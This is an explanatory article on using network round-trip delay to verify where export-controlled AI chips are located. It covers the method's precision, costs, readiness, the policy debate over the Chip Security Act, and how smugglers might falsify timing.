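# Can network delay reliably locate export-controlled AI chips? Precision, spoofing and evasion

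## How does timing a chip's replies show where it is, and why not use GPS?

Delay-based location verification checks roughly where an AI chip is by timing its replies to servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives quickly enough can only have come from nearby. Computer scientists first developed the technique largely to check where cloud companies really kept their customers' data. Since 2024, researchers have proposed using it to detect chips smuggled past US export controls. Some call it ping-based location verification, after the ping, a short network message that one machine sends to another only to time the answer.

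The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, enforces the rules, but it has little sight of a chip after the first sale. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traces routes into China through university purchases and Southeast Asian transshipment. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, though such figures extrapolate from the cases that came to light. BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and some visits abroad. None of this gives it a reliable way to know where chips end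 up after export, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The chip designers may not know either. When senators asked Nvidia's chief executive in December 2026 how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the diversion allegations, he gave no clear answer, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

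### From a reply to a distance

Brass and Aarne worked out how the method could apply to AI chips in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe much the same exchange:

1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server, meaning a trusted server at a known place.
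2. The server sends a challenge, typically a fresh random number, and notes the time.
3. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key held in its hardware and sends the result back.
4. The server notes the time again, which gives the round-trip time, and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
5. The server converts the round-trip time into a distance.

The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature is a form of attestation, a cryptographic proof of which chip sent the reply, and it is reliable as long as the key stays secret. The server measures the delay, so an owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

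Letting the chip do the measuring would be riskier. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus says the owner of a private data centre could run imitation Google servers inside it. The chip would then measure a delay of 5 milliseconds to an imitation server instead of a real one. Best's remedy is to authenticate the servers as well.

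Most AI chips cannot run the whole exchange alone. An anonymous implementation outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven professors, has the machine's ordinary processor relay the messages while the AI chip does the signing. Each landmark server typically takes the measurement 20 times and keeps the shortest result, which is the least distorted by congestion because congestion can only add time.

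Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. That is 200 km per millisecond. If T is the one-way time in milliseconds, the greatest distance in kilometres at which the chip can be, the distance bound, is

D = T × 200

The server measures only the round-trip time and takes half of it as T, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km. This limit holds even if traffic takes one route out and a slower one back, because the signal has to cover the distance D twice, which takes at least 2D/200 milliseconds in total. Unequal routes can, however, make half the round-trip time a poor estimate of the one-way time.

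Brass and Aarne illustrate the formula with real network measurements and a hypothetical landmark server in Osaka. First, a Japanese company installs a chip in central Tokyo. The average one-way time to Osaka is 4.665 ms, which at 200 km per ms gives a maximum distance of 933 km. A circle of that radius around Osaka excludes all of China. The company then resells the chip to a restricted Chinese buyer, who installs it in Shanghai. The one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the maximum distance to 4,848 km. The larger circle includes Shanghai and much of the rest of China, as well as Tokyo.

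The smaller circle includes part of North Korea. Brass and Aarne discount that possibility because the country is so poorly connected to the internet that a chip there could hardly reach Osaka in under 5 ms, and because its traffic would look odd in other ways. That conclusion rests on a judgement about networks as well as on the timing. A second landmark server could settle the matter by measurement. Each server's timing gives its own circle, and the chip must lie inside all of them, so another circle can shrink the possible region but never enlarge it. In the Tokyo case, a server in Tokyo would probably give a circle small enough to exclude North Korea.

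Some versions of the method draw smaller circles by replacing the speed of light in fibre with a measured relation between delay and distance. The landmark servers first time each other to learn this relation on the networks around them. The unsigned outline suggests a curve chosen so that about 95% of the observed measurements fall within it. The result is more precise, but it is a statistical estimate rather than a physical limit, so a chip with an unusually fast connection can be outside the circle.

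### Why a long delay proves nothing

A short delay is evidence that the chip is near, but a long delay is not evidence that it is far away, because a bad connection can also cause one. The measurement only lets officials "rule out that the chip is further away", as Erich Grunewald of IAPS puts it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The 24.24 ms delay for the chip in Shanghai could also come from a chip in Tokyo with a bad connection.

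Bad connections are common because internet traffic follows commercial agreements between networks and often takes indirect routes. Brass and Aarne describe a message that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. They also report an average round-trip time of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is around nine times as far away. With a round-trip time of 356 ms, the formula gives a bound of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a round-trip time above 200 ms can't rule out any location.

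Brass and Aarne suggest a hard limit of a certain number of milliseconds, beyond which the system treats the chip as one that might be in a restricted country. O'Gara and colleagues would likewise have regulators "assume the worst" about slow replies. Under this rule, a smuggler cannot clear a chip by slowing its replies. But honest owners with poor connections will face false alarms, where the system cannot clear a chip that is in a permitted place. A missed diversion, where the system clears a chip that is in a restricted place, can happen only if a reply travels faster than the designers allowed for or comes from something other than the chip.

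Brass and Aarne distinguish two problems, and the asymmetry matters more for the first. The general geolocation problem is to find a chip anywhere in the world without knowing beforehand where it might be. Solving it would let regulators trace stolen chips or notice a large undeclared cluster, but it requires getting information from long delays, where the method is weakest. The anti-smuggling problem is only to show that a chip is not in a restricted country. One quick reply to one well-placed landmark server can be enough for that, and the system never has to locate an uncleared chip. Brass and Aarne think the general problem still needs work, but that a solution to the anti-smuggling problem is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

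The easier task is still hard near a border. To clear a chip, the distance bound has to be smaller than the distance from the landmark server to the nearest restricted territory. A server 1,000 km from that territory can clear any chip that replies within 10 ms. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a server in Gdansk would need a reply within about 1 ms. Seoul and Qingdao, in China, are about 600 km apart, which allows 6 ms. (Seoul is much closer than that to North Korea.)

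### Who might cheat

How secure the system has to be depends on who is trying to defeat it. Brass and Aarne borrow three classes of adversary from earlier work on chip security:

- Minimally adversarial actors spend little on attacks and very much want to avoid discovery. The example is a US technology company.
- Covertly adversarial actors will spend substantial resources but still don't want anyone to catch them. International shell companies belong here.
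- Openly adversarial actors will spend a great deal and are indifferent to discovery, as a rogue state or its intelligence agency might be.

Almost any method works against the first class, because the threat of punishment is most of what deters it. The second class does most of the smuggling, sometimes with help from the third. Brass and Aarne expect delay-based location verification to deter most covert actors, because they would have to keep a false location consistent all the time. They concede that a determined state could probably get around it, but argue that it would still have to pay for the equipment and staff.

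### Satellites, radio maps and inspectors

GPS is far more precise. The ranges below for the first three methods come from Brass and Aarne. The last three methods appear in Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

| Method | Precision | What the chip's owner has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | about 3–100 m | an antenna with a clear view of the sky |
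| Wi-Fi and cell-tower positioning | about 50–500 m in most cities | an antenna in range of mapped transmitters |
| Delay-based location verification | about 10–1,000 km | a network connection open to the landmark servers |
| On-site inspection | exact, for the chips inspected | entry to the building and its inventory records |
| Video inspection | exact, for the chips on camera | fixed cameras, or staff who carry one |
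| Random return request | as far as a courier can bring a chip in 24–48 hours | the chip itself, out of service during the check |

GPS is too easy to fake. A receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals, and someone then has to report that position to the regulator. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. Brass and Aarne cite one demonstration that cost about $200 and another in which researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments registering anything wrong. A smuggler, who controls the building where the receiver is, would be better placed than those researchers. GPS reception is also poor in data centres because of the metal and radio interference. When location is measured by timing replies, an attacker who wants a chip to seem closer to a landmark server has to get a genuine signed reply back sooner,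 and the speed of light limits how much sooner it can arrive.

Authentication is making satellite positioning harder to spoof. Since July 2025, Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has offered a free service called OSNMA, which lets a receiver check that the navigation message really came from Galileo. EUSPA, the EU's space agency, states in *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing but makes it significantly harder. OSNMA authenticates the content of the message, such as the satellites' orbits and clocks, but not the signal arrival times from which a receiver calculates its position. A separate service will protect those measurements. According to Fernandez Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, it will be tested in 2026 and begin regular operation after 2027.

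Even then, an attacker could try to record genuine signals and replay them, and O'Gara and colleagues think that defending against this may require a secure clock near the chip. A more basic problem is that a satellite signal locates the antenna, and the owner decides how much cable or network lies between it and the chip. Satellite positioning therefore looks more useful as a supplement to timing than as a replacement for it. Both O'Gara and colleagues and the unsigned outline suggest it for data centres close to restricted countries, where timing over the internet is too coarse.

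Positioning by Wi-Fi or cell tower depends on the chip reporting which transmitters it can detect, and on an up-to-date map of those transmitters. Locating a chip by its internet address needs no antenna, but a VPN, which routes traffic through another machine, changes the address the regulator sees. Brass and Aarne consider all these methods insecure against a technically capable opponent. Even so, geolocation in practice relied mostly on internet addresses and on the GPS in hand-held devices, as the computer scientist AbdelRahman Abdou observed in 2018. Users of those devices usually have no strong reason to cheat.

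An inspector can avoid radio and network problems by going to the data centre and comparing serial numbers with the records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective but invasive, and too costly for routine use. Inspectors can also be deceived. A 2026 indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to fool inspectors, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment runs and, for a stronger check, ask a powered-on chip for cryptographic attestation, the same signed reply that delay-based location verification depends on.

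Video inspection is cheaper but easier to fake, particularly now that software can generate a convincing live feed. To counter this, auditors can give staff unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald rate video inspection as moderately effective.

Another proposed option, the random return request, checks a chip's location by shipping time instead of signal time. BIS would pick a chip by serial number and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or similar office, on the reasoning that a chip already in another country would be hard to deliver in time. The burden on owners may be modest, since operators of one fleet of 1,056 controlled chips already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. Embassy staff would have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers, and BIS would need a chip registry that records each chip's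 owner and declared location.

These physical checks can also be used on a chip in a warehouse. Delay-based location verification works only once the chip has power and a network connection, so it cannot detect a diversion while the chip is in transit.

The fullest comparison so far is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University. It judges methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The methods include physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and satellite, network and ping-based geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. According to Tavenner, the rest fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

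CSET and Avellar and Grunewald seem to disagree about mail-in inspections. CSET rules them out on security grounds, while Avellar and Grunewald give random return requests their highest rating for effectiveness. Part of the reason is probably that CSET requires a method to pass every test, whereas Avellar and Grunewald count a method as useful if it makes evasion more expensive. For smuggling, the second standard seems more sensible, as long as nobody treats a returned chip as proof about the thousands that weren't returned.

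They mostly agree on how to divide the work between pings and inspections. CSET prefers ping-based verification to physical inspection as the main system because it is more cost-effective and copes better as the number of chips grows. Inspectors would then follow up the leads from the pings. CSET also warns that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

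## How precisely can it place a chip, and can it be built at scale?

The distance bound for an honest chip is usually much larger than the true distance. In Brass and Aarne's example, Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, but the delay gave a bound of 933 km, 2.3 times the true distance. The ratio was about 3.6 for the chip in Shanghai. The ratios were higher in their Seoul measurements, at about 40 for Shanghai but only about four for Bratislava, which is on another continent.

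Part of the excess delay comes from indirect routes. According to the unsigned outline, internet providers in countries with weaker infrastructure sometimes send even domestic traffic abroad and back. Congestion adds delay at routers, and relaying and signing the challenge also take time.

Keeping the shortest of 20 measurements removes much of the congestion, but it does nothing about a detour that all 20 messages take, or about the time the chip needs to sign. (The Seoul figures are averages, so the shortest measurements would look somewhat better.)

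### Calibration and false alarms

To correct for detours, the landmark servers calibrate by timing each other. Suppose servers 400 km apart in Japan regularly need 9.3 ms for a round trip. A signal could travel at most about 930 km each way in that time, but calibration would show that 9.3 ms on those networks usually means a distance closer to 400 km, so the system would draw a smaller circle. The relation between delay and distance varies by server and region and changes as networks change, so the servers have to keep recalibrating.

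About 5% of measurements fall outside the calibration curve. If ten servers each had an independent 5% chance of drawing too small a circle, there would be a 40% chance that at least one circle excluded the chip's true position. A calibrated system therefore needs a rule for handling conflicting circles. The greater danger for export controls is that too small a circle could lead the system to clear a chip on the wrong side of a border. A cautious system might use only the physical limit to clear chips, and use the calibrated estimate to decide which of the remaining chips to investigate first.

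But relying on the physical limit means more false alarms. Brass and Aarne considered an especially strict version, which assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, in case an adversary has a radio or laser link faster than fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip time then allows a distance of 150 km instead of 100 km. After experimenting with real ping times, they expected this version to produce false alarms often, perhaps in more than half of cases. They suggest calibration could reduce the rate, but treat the problem as unsolved. If the rate stayed near half, investigators would spend most of their time on honest owners.

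False alarms also have more ordinary causes. Most data centres' firewalls block outside pings until the owner changes the settings. A data centre may switch internet providers, or a cable may fail. The unsigned outline proposes comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings persist. Analysts would then trace the messages' route, check it against databases of internet addresses and, if necessary, ask the internet provider about its network. This takes staff time, which matters for the cost estimates below.

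### What the tests have measured

The outline relies on two designs from general research on locating computers. VerLoc, published by Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz in 2022, is a method for decentralised networks. BFT-PoLoc, published by Peiyao Sheng and colleagues in 2024, estimates a probable region instead of a single point and tolerates some share of faulty or captured servers.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested rented AI chips to see whether a cloud customer could check a provider's claims about its hardware, including its location. For two of the chips, Nvidia's B200 and the older V100, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement probes with registered positions, in place of landmark servers.

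| Test | Servers or probes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VerLoc, Europe | 80, sampled from a network of 3,500 | median error under 100 km |
| BFT-PoLoc, United States | 450 | similar to VerLoc |
| Alpay and Alpay, B200 | 169, one of them discarded | within 44 km of the claimed site |
| Alpay and Alpay, V100 | 167 | within 270 km of the claimed site |
| Alpay and Alpay, machine in Sofia | 30 that answered, out of 48 | tightest circle 3,168 km in radius |

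The results for the rented chips depended largely on the distance to the nearest useful server. One probe near the B200 received a reply in 0.79 ms, which gives a circle with a radius of 79 km. The V100 had no probe that close, and its tightest circle had a radius of 298 km. Both tests still ruled out all 11 decoy locations that Alpay and Alpay tried, but the decoys in such a test can be much further away than a real border.

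In the Sofia test, the rented machine timed its own pings to a small set of fixed servers, whereas many probes around the world had timed the B200 and the V100. The test ruled out 9 of 11 decoys but could not rule out Reykjavik. A circle with a radius of 3,168 km around any city in mainland Europe includes some Russian territory, so a regulator could not have cleared this machine by timing alone. Alpay and Alpay turned to other evidence, such as which company ran the network. Because the set-ups differed, the gap between 44 km and 3,168 km reflects the measurement method as much as the machines' locations.

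Even the B200 result somewhat overstates how precisely a chip could be placed, because the probes timed an open network port on the host machine and left out the time a chip would need to sign a challenge. The discarded probe reported a reply in under a millisecond even though its registered position was far away. That is physically impossible, so the registered position was almost certainly wrong. Alpay and Alpay found the error by looking for a location that agreed with as many probes as possible. This would have been much harder with only two or three servers in range, so an enforcement system has to verify the positions of its own servers first.

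VerLoc's median error of under 100 km means that half of its estimates were at least that accurate, but the other half could be much worse, and large errors cause trouble near a border. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill of that name, puts the method's precision at about 50 miles (80 km). That is plausible for a chip in a well-connected region with a server nearby, but optimistic as a general figure. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* gives a range of tens to hundreds of miles, which fits the measurements better.

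VerLoc's and BFT-PoLoc's results come from Europe and the United States, where networks are dense. Neither the anonymous outline nor Brass and Aarne cite a field trial in Southeast Asia, although many smuggling routes run through it. The outline acknowledges that accuracy in the permitted countries still "requires empirical validation".

### How far apart the servers can be

The number of servers depends on how close the restricted territory is. Suppose that the distance bound is typically s times the true distance, and that a landmark server is B km from the nearest restricted territory. The bound has to be smaller than B, so the server can clear honest chips within a radius of

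r = B / s

London is about 1,400 km from Kaliningrad. If s is 2.3, as between Tokyo and Osaka, a server in London can clear chips up to about 600 km away, including those in Ireland, the Netherlands and much of France. A server in Gdansk, 100 km from Kaliningrad, can clear chips only within about 43 km, an area about 1/200 as large.

Brass and Aarne therefore expect a few servers each to be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, they would place one in each major city or small region. According to the outline, areas across the Taiwan Strait from China and across the border from North Korea need especially dense coverage. The strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, which allows a round-trip time of at most 1.3 ms, and Seoul is about 40 km from North Korea, which allows at most 0.4 ms. Even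 the 0.79 ms measured from the probe closest to the B200 would have been too long to clear a chip in Seoul.

Singapore and Malaysia are less obvious cases. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a reply to a server in Singapore within about 20 ms could show that a local chip is not in China. A chip in Singapore should easily reply that fast unless its traffic takes a long detour. Ruling out China is much harder for a chip in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border.

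Singapore is a difficult case if officials want to check that a chip is still in the country where its owner registered it. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km away, which leaves a margin of 3 ms. The Malaysian state of Johor lies across a narrow strait, and timing over the internet cannot realistically distinguish it from Singapore. This matters because smugglers often import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia and then re-export them. A move between two permitted neighbours could be an early sign of diversion, and the system would probably miss it.

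### How many servers, and at what price

Published cost estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because they count different things. In 2024, Brass and Aarne thought that several dozen servers at most would be enough to address smuggling, and that the whole scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. They estimated that each server would cost $1,500–3,000 to install and $2,000–6,500 a year to run, but called these figures extremely tentative. Forty servers at the top of both ranges would cost $900,000 over three years, which is consistent with their total.

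Avellar and Grunewald give a much higher estimate of $2.5–12.5 million a year for the server network, plus up to $1 million to develop the firmware. They credit this to Brass and Aarne, but the annual range does not appear in Brass and Aarne's report. It matches the total from an estimate that Transformer attributed to IAPS in 2025, of 100–500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. Transformer interviewed Grunewald, who works at IAPS, but did not name a publication, so the reasoning behind the server count and the cost per server is unclear. The $1 million figure covered the whole system in 2024 but covers only the firmware in the later estimates.

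The upper end of the server count may come from research with a more ambitious aim. AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and BFT-PoLoc used 450 in the United States alone. Showing that a chip is not in China takes far fewer, so a few dozen is a reasonable guess for a first system focused on high-risk countries. Several hundred would be closer to what a regulator needs to check declared locations in many countries. The gap in price per server, from $6,500 to $25,000, is harder to explain. Better security and direct network connections could account for some of it, but neither estimate includes a full breakdown.

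Renting servers from cloud companies would save money. The outline recommends it, but advises against data centres that rely on a private backbone network, which can add delay between the server and the chip owner's internet provider. Many large cloud companies have such networks, so the cheapest servers may not give the most precise locations. Sharing servers between chip designers would also save money. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends a common protocol for this purpose, but would let Nvidia start alone.

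CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". Even $12.5 million a year would be under 3% of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027, and very little for Nvidia. The larger expense may be investigating the chips the system cannot clear. The estimates for servers and firmware don't include these investigations, and nobody can calculate their cost without knowing the false alarm rate.

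### The dispute over readiness

The chip's part of the system looks close to ready. Engineers have built what Avellar and Grunewald call a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100, and demonstrated it using servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service. The demonstration shows that a chip already on the market can answer an authenticated ping, but not how many compliant chips a worldwide system would fail to clear.

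Nvidia would have to write the firmware. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that this would not be much work because the chips already have the hardware they need for communication. By one IAPS estimate, a rollout could take as little as six months. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress to require location verification on exported AI chips, would allow 180 days. Some critics call that unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years, which is a strong objection to new hardware but a much weaker one to a firmware update.

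Nvidia acknowledged in 2025 that software to transmit limited data, including a chip's location, would be "technically feasible to develop". According to Avellar and Grunewald, the company has since confirmed that it is developing location verification based on communication delays with its own servers, starting with its Blackwell chips. The feature is part of Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring large numbers of chips. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the feature can indicate which country a chip is in, but only for operators who sign up. Smugglers have no reason to sign up, so Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that the idea works technically than that it would catch them.

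Industry groups remain opposed to a mandate. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calling the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome". They asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation, and for the technology to be "validated at a global deployment scale" first. CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of it as evidence against the method.

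The H100 prototype removes most of the doubt about whether a chip can carry out its side of the verification, but the associations are right that nobody has shown how the network performs across many countries and thousands of data centres. A trial with a few hundred chips at known sites in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan would give a first measure of the false-alarm rate without requiring a worldwide mandate. CSET proposes a similar approach on a larger scale, in which companies would begin with whatever form of location verification they prefer and BIS could impose a single method after a testing period. For a ping-based system, CSET would have a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, while Avellar and Grunewald would have the chip makers run them.

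The associations also object that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning cut off from outside networks, and so could not answer pings. CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill would let such sites use on-site audits or certification by a US-headquartered company instead. That answers the legal objection, but every site that uses these alternatives would still need the inspections that timing was supposed to reduce.

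*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's regional customers, or an intermediary with ties to China. Delay-based location verification cannot tell these uses apart. It was designed to detect chips that have physically moved, and remote access from China would need separate rules.

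The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald still described it as a bill in September. The bill calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so it would allow but not require delay-based location verification.

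## Can the timing be falsified?

Most tests so far measured machines whose owners had no reason to interfere. A smuggler could try to falsify the timing in four ways: by slowing every reply, by slowing only the replies to certain landmark servers, by using a connection faster than the public internet, or by taking over the servers. Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based location verification as highly effective but accept that people can evade it. How much a smuggler gains depends largely on what the system is meant to establish about a chip and how it converts time into distance.

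### Slowing every reply

An owner can delay a chip's replies by holding them back or sending them on a longer route. This increases every distance bound and enlarges the region where the circles overlap.

Suppose an owner registers a chip in Gdansk but runs it in Kaliningrad, about 100 km away. One possible test checks whether the chip could be in Gdansk, and the chip fails only if a reply reaches some server too quickly to have come from there. Slower replies enlarge the circles of possible locations, so they can only make Gdansk look more plausible. A reply that took a full second would be consistent with anywhere on Earth. According to Brass and Aarne, some academic designs don't count added delay as an attack, because they check only that the declared location is inside the region. For export controls, it matters a great deal whether the region also includes places like Kaliningrad.

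Under a stricter test, like the hard limit on delay that Brass and Aarne suggest, a chip passes only if the measured delay rules out every restricted location. Added delay can then only turn a pass into a fail.

The same reasoning applies to VPNs and ordinary proxies. They can hide a chip's internet address, but the challenge still has to reach the chip and the signed reply still has to come back, and the detour takes time. The unsigned outline states that VPNs, proxies and artificial delay "cannot defeat" the system. That is right if the proxy only forwards messages and the system enforces a strict maximum delay. It is wrong for a system that checks only whether the declared site is possible. (A machine that holds the chip's key and answers in its place is a separate problem.)

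Slow replies can still help a smuggler under the strict test, because they put the chip among the many that the system can't clear. Brass and Aarne note that it is very hard to tell whether a vague location estimate comes from interference or from a poor network. They mention comparing each chip's delay with its own history as one remedy. If the delay suddenly jumps or drops, someone may have moved the chip, although a change in the data centre's connection would look the same. The comparison also assumes that the early delays weren't falsified.

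### Slowing some replies

If an owner slows replies to certain servers, only the circles around those servers grow. The region stretches in one direction and its centre moves, which can mislead a system that reports the centre as the chip's location.

The detection figures that researchers usually quote come from *Dude, where's that IP?* (Gill, Ganjali and colleagues, 2010), which simulated this kind of manipulation using delays measured between 50 computers on PlanetLab, a research network. Each computer took a turn as the target while the other 49 acted as landmark servers, and the simulated adversary tried to make the target appear at each of 50 false locations, for 2,500 attempts in all. The adversary knew where every landmark server was, and could add delay but not remove it.

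The adversary could usually move the target's apparent location in roughly the intended direction, but not very accurately. Within North America, the apparent location missed the intended one by a median of 1,143 km, or 671 km if the adversary also knew how the servers converted delay into distance. With errors this large, the adversary couldn't choose the city where a target appeared to be, but it could often change the country. It made the three Canadian targets appear to be in the United States 65% of the time, or 89% when it knew the conversion.

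The manipulation can often be detected because it enlarges the estimated region. When Gill and colleagues discarded every result with a region larger than 1,000,000 km², roughly the area of Texas and California combined, only 36% of attempts went undetected. Adversaries who knew how the servers converted delay to distance were more accurate but easier to detect, because they had to add more delay. The size limit removed 83% of their results.

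Brass and Aarne summarise the study as finding that an adversary can move the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection, and better odds over shorter distances. In the study itself, 74% is the figure for all attempted moves under 1,000 km combined, and it depends on the limit set on the region's size. A region of 1,000,000 km² is about ten times the size of South Korea, so a regulator would need a much smaller limit near a border. A smaller limit would catch more manipulation but also reject more chips whose timing had not been manipulated.

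Added delay also cannot remove the chip's true location from the region if the system uses a physical limit to draw the circles. If the chip is in China, the region will include part of China wherever its centre is, so a system that checks the whole region will not clear the chip. Gill and colleagues found that if a target is outside the area containing the servers, added delay cannot make it appear to be inside. They advise placing servers in any region that an adversary might want to fake.

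This makes one of Brass and Aarne's examples look less worrying. They imagine someone running chips in South Africa that are registered in Canada, and selectively slowing replies to make the chips appear to be in Canada. If the system had servers in Canada, none would get a quick reply, so it would have no grounds for clearing the chips.

### Faster links

O'Gara and colleagues worry more about replies that arrive too fast, because these make a chip seem closer to a server than it is. The chip can't sign a challenge before receiving it, so a smuggler can only speed up the reply with a better connection. Privately leased optical fibre, known as dark fibre, avoids much of the congestion and many of the detours of the public internet.

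Most research on locating computers assumes that nobody has such a connection, so Brass and Aarne found no published calculation of how much delay an adversary could save. They expect the effect to depend on where the servers are. If servers surround the chip evenly, faster replies shrink the region around its true location, which works against a smuggler. If most of the servers are on one side, the region probably shifts towards them and shrinks, making the estimate look more precise when it is wrong. The uneven case is the realistic one, because in every study they surveyed, the target was nearer the edge of the estimated region than its centre.

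But ordinary dark fibre is still glass. A signal sent through it can arrive sooner than an estimate calibrated on the public internet predicts, though no sooner than the speed of light in glass fibre allows. To go faster, the signal has to travel through air or space, and even then it can't exceed the speed of light in a vacuum. Radio and laser links send signals this way, and so does hollow-core fibre, a newer type that guides light through air at close to its speed in a vacuum. Companies already use hollow-core fibre on some routes where small delays matter, such as those for financial trading.

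The Osaka server in Brass and Aarne's example shows the difference. The honest chip in Tokyo had a one-way time of 4.665 ms, or 9.33 ms for the round trip. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so a round trip over a perfectly straight link takes at least 13.6 ms in glass fibre and 9.1 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum. Any real link would be slower, and the round trip took about 48 ms over the public internet. The table gives the distance bound from Osaka under three conversion rules. The calibrated rule assumes, as before, that 9.33 ms normally means 400 km.

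| Conversion rule | Honest chip in Tokyo, 9.33 ms | Chip in Shanghai on ideal glass fibre, 13.6 ms | Chip in Shanghai on an ideal link at vacuum speed, 9.1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated estimate, about 43 km per ms | 400 km, excludes China | 580 km, wrongly excludes China | 390 km, wrongly excludes China |
| Light in glass fibre, 100 km per ms | 933 km, excludes China | 1,360 km, includes Shanghai | 910 km, wrongly excludes China |
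| Light in a vacuum, 150 km per ms | 1,400 km, includes Shanghai | 2,040 km, includes Shanghai | 1,360 km, includes Shanghai |

Under the calibrated rule, a very good fibre would be enough to cause a missed diversion. The vacuum rule never wrongly clears the chip in Shanghai, but it no longer clears the chip that really is in Tokyo either, because 4.665 ms at 300 km per ms allows a distance of about 1,400 km. A circle of that radius around Osaka only just reaches Shanghai, but it also includes part of north-east China, whose nearest corner is less than 1,000 km from Osaka. Brass and Aarne thought this kind of false alarm might affect more than half of chips under the vacuum rule.

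The ideal vacuum-speed link from Shanghai is slightly faster than the honest chip's ordinary connection from Tokyo, so no rule for converting delay to distance could separate the two using Osaka's timing alone. A server in Tokyo could separate them, because a 2 ms reply would put the chip within 300 km even under the vacuum-speed rule, whereas a reply from Shanghai would take more than 11 ms by any means.

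Radio and laser links may be impractical because, as Brass and Aarne point out, the signal would have to switch from fibre to radio or laser and back, and each switch adds delay. Satellites don't help in faking short distances, because the signal also has to travel up and down. With a satellite 550 km overhead, a one-way signal travels at least 1,100 km, which takes about 3.7 ms, while straight fibre could cover the 600 km between Qingdao and Seoul in 3 ms.

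A short ground link by radio, laser or hollow-core fibre is a more realistic concern, particularly near a border, where the vacuum rule is hardest to use. The fastest reply in the B200 test by Alpay and Alpay took 0.79 ms, which puts the chip within 79 km at fibre speed but only within about 119 km at vacuum speed. With the larger bound, a reply that fast to a server in Gdansk would no longer rule out Kaliningrad as the chip's location.

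Brass and Aarne would start with the fibre limit and switch to the vacuum limit if faster links proved a serious problem. This seems sensible for most of the world. But where a server is close to the chip and far from any restricted country, the vacuum limit has little downside, so a regulator might as well use it from the start.

The unsigned outline treats fast links as less of a threat, saying that attacks using dark fibre or satellites need significant resources and specialised knowledge, and that further checks might expose them. Brass and Aarne, whose work the outline builds on, think leasing dark fibre would probably not be very hard for covert or open adversaries, many of whom may already have some. They conclude that even the best current methods can't reliably locate chips held by such adversaries in every case.

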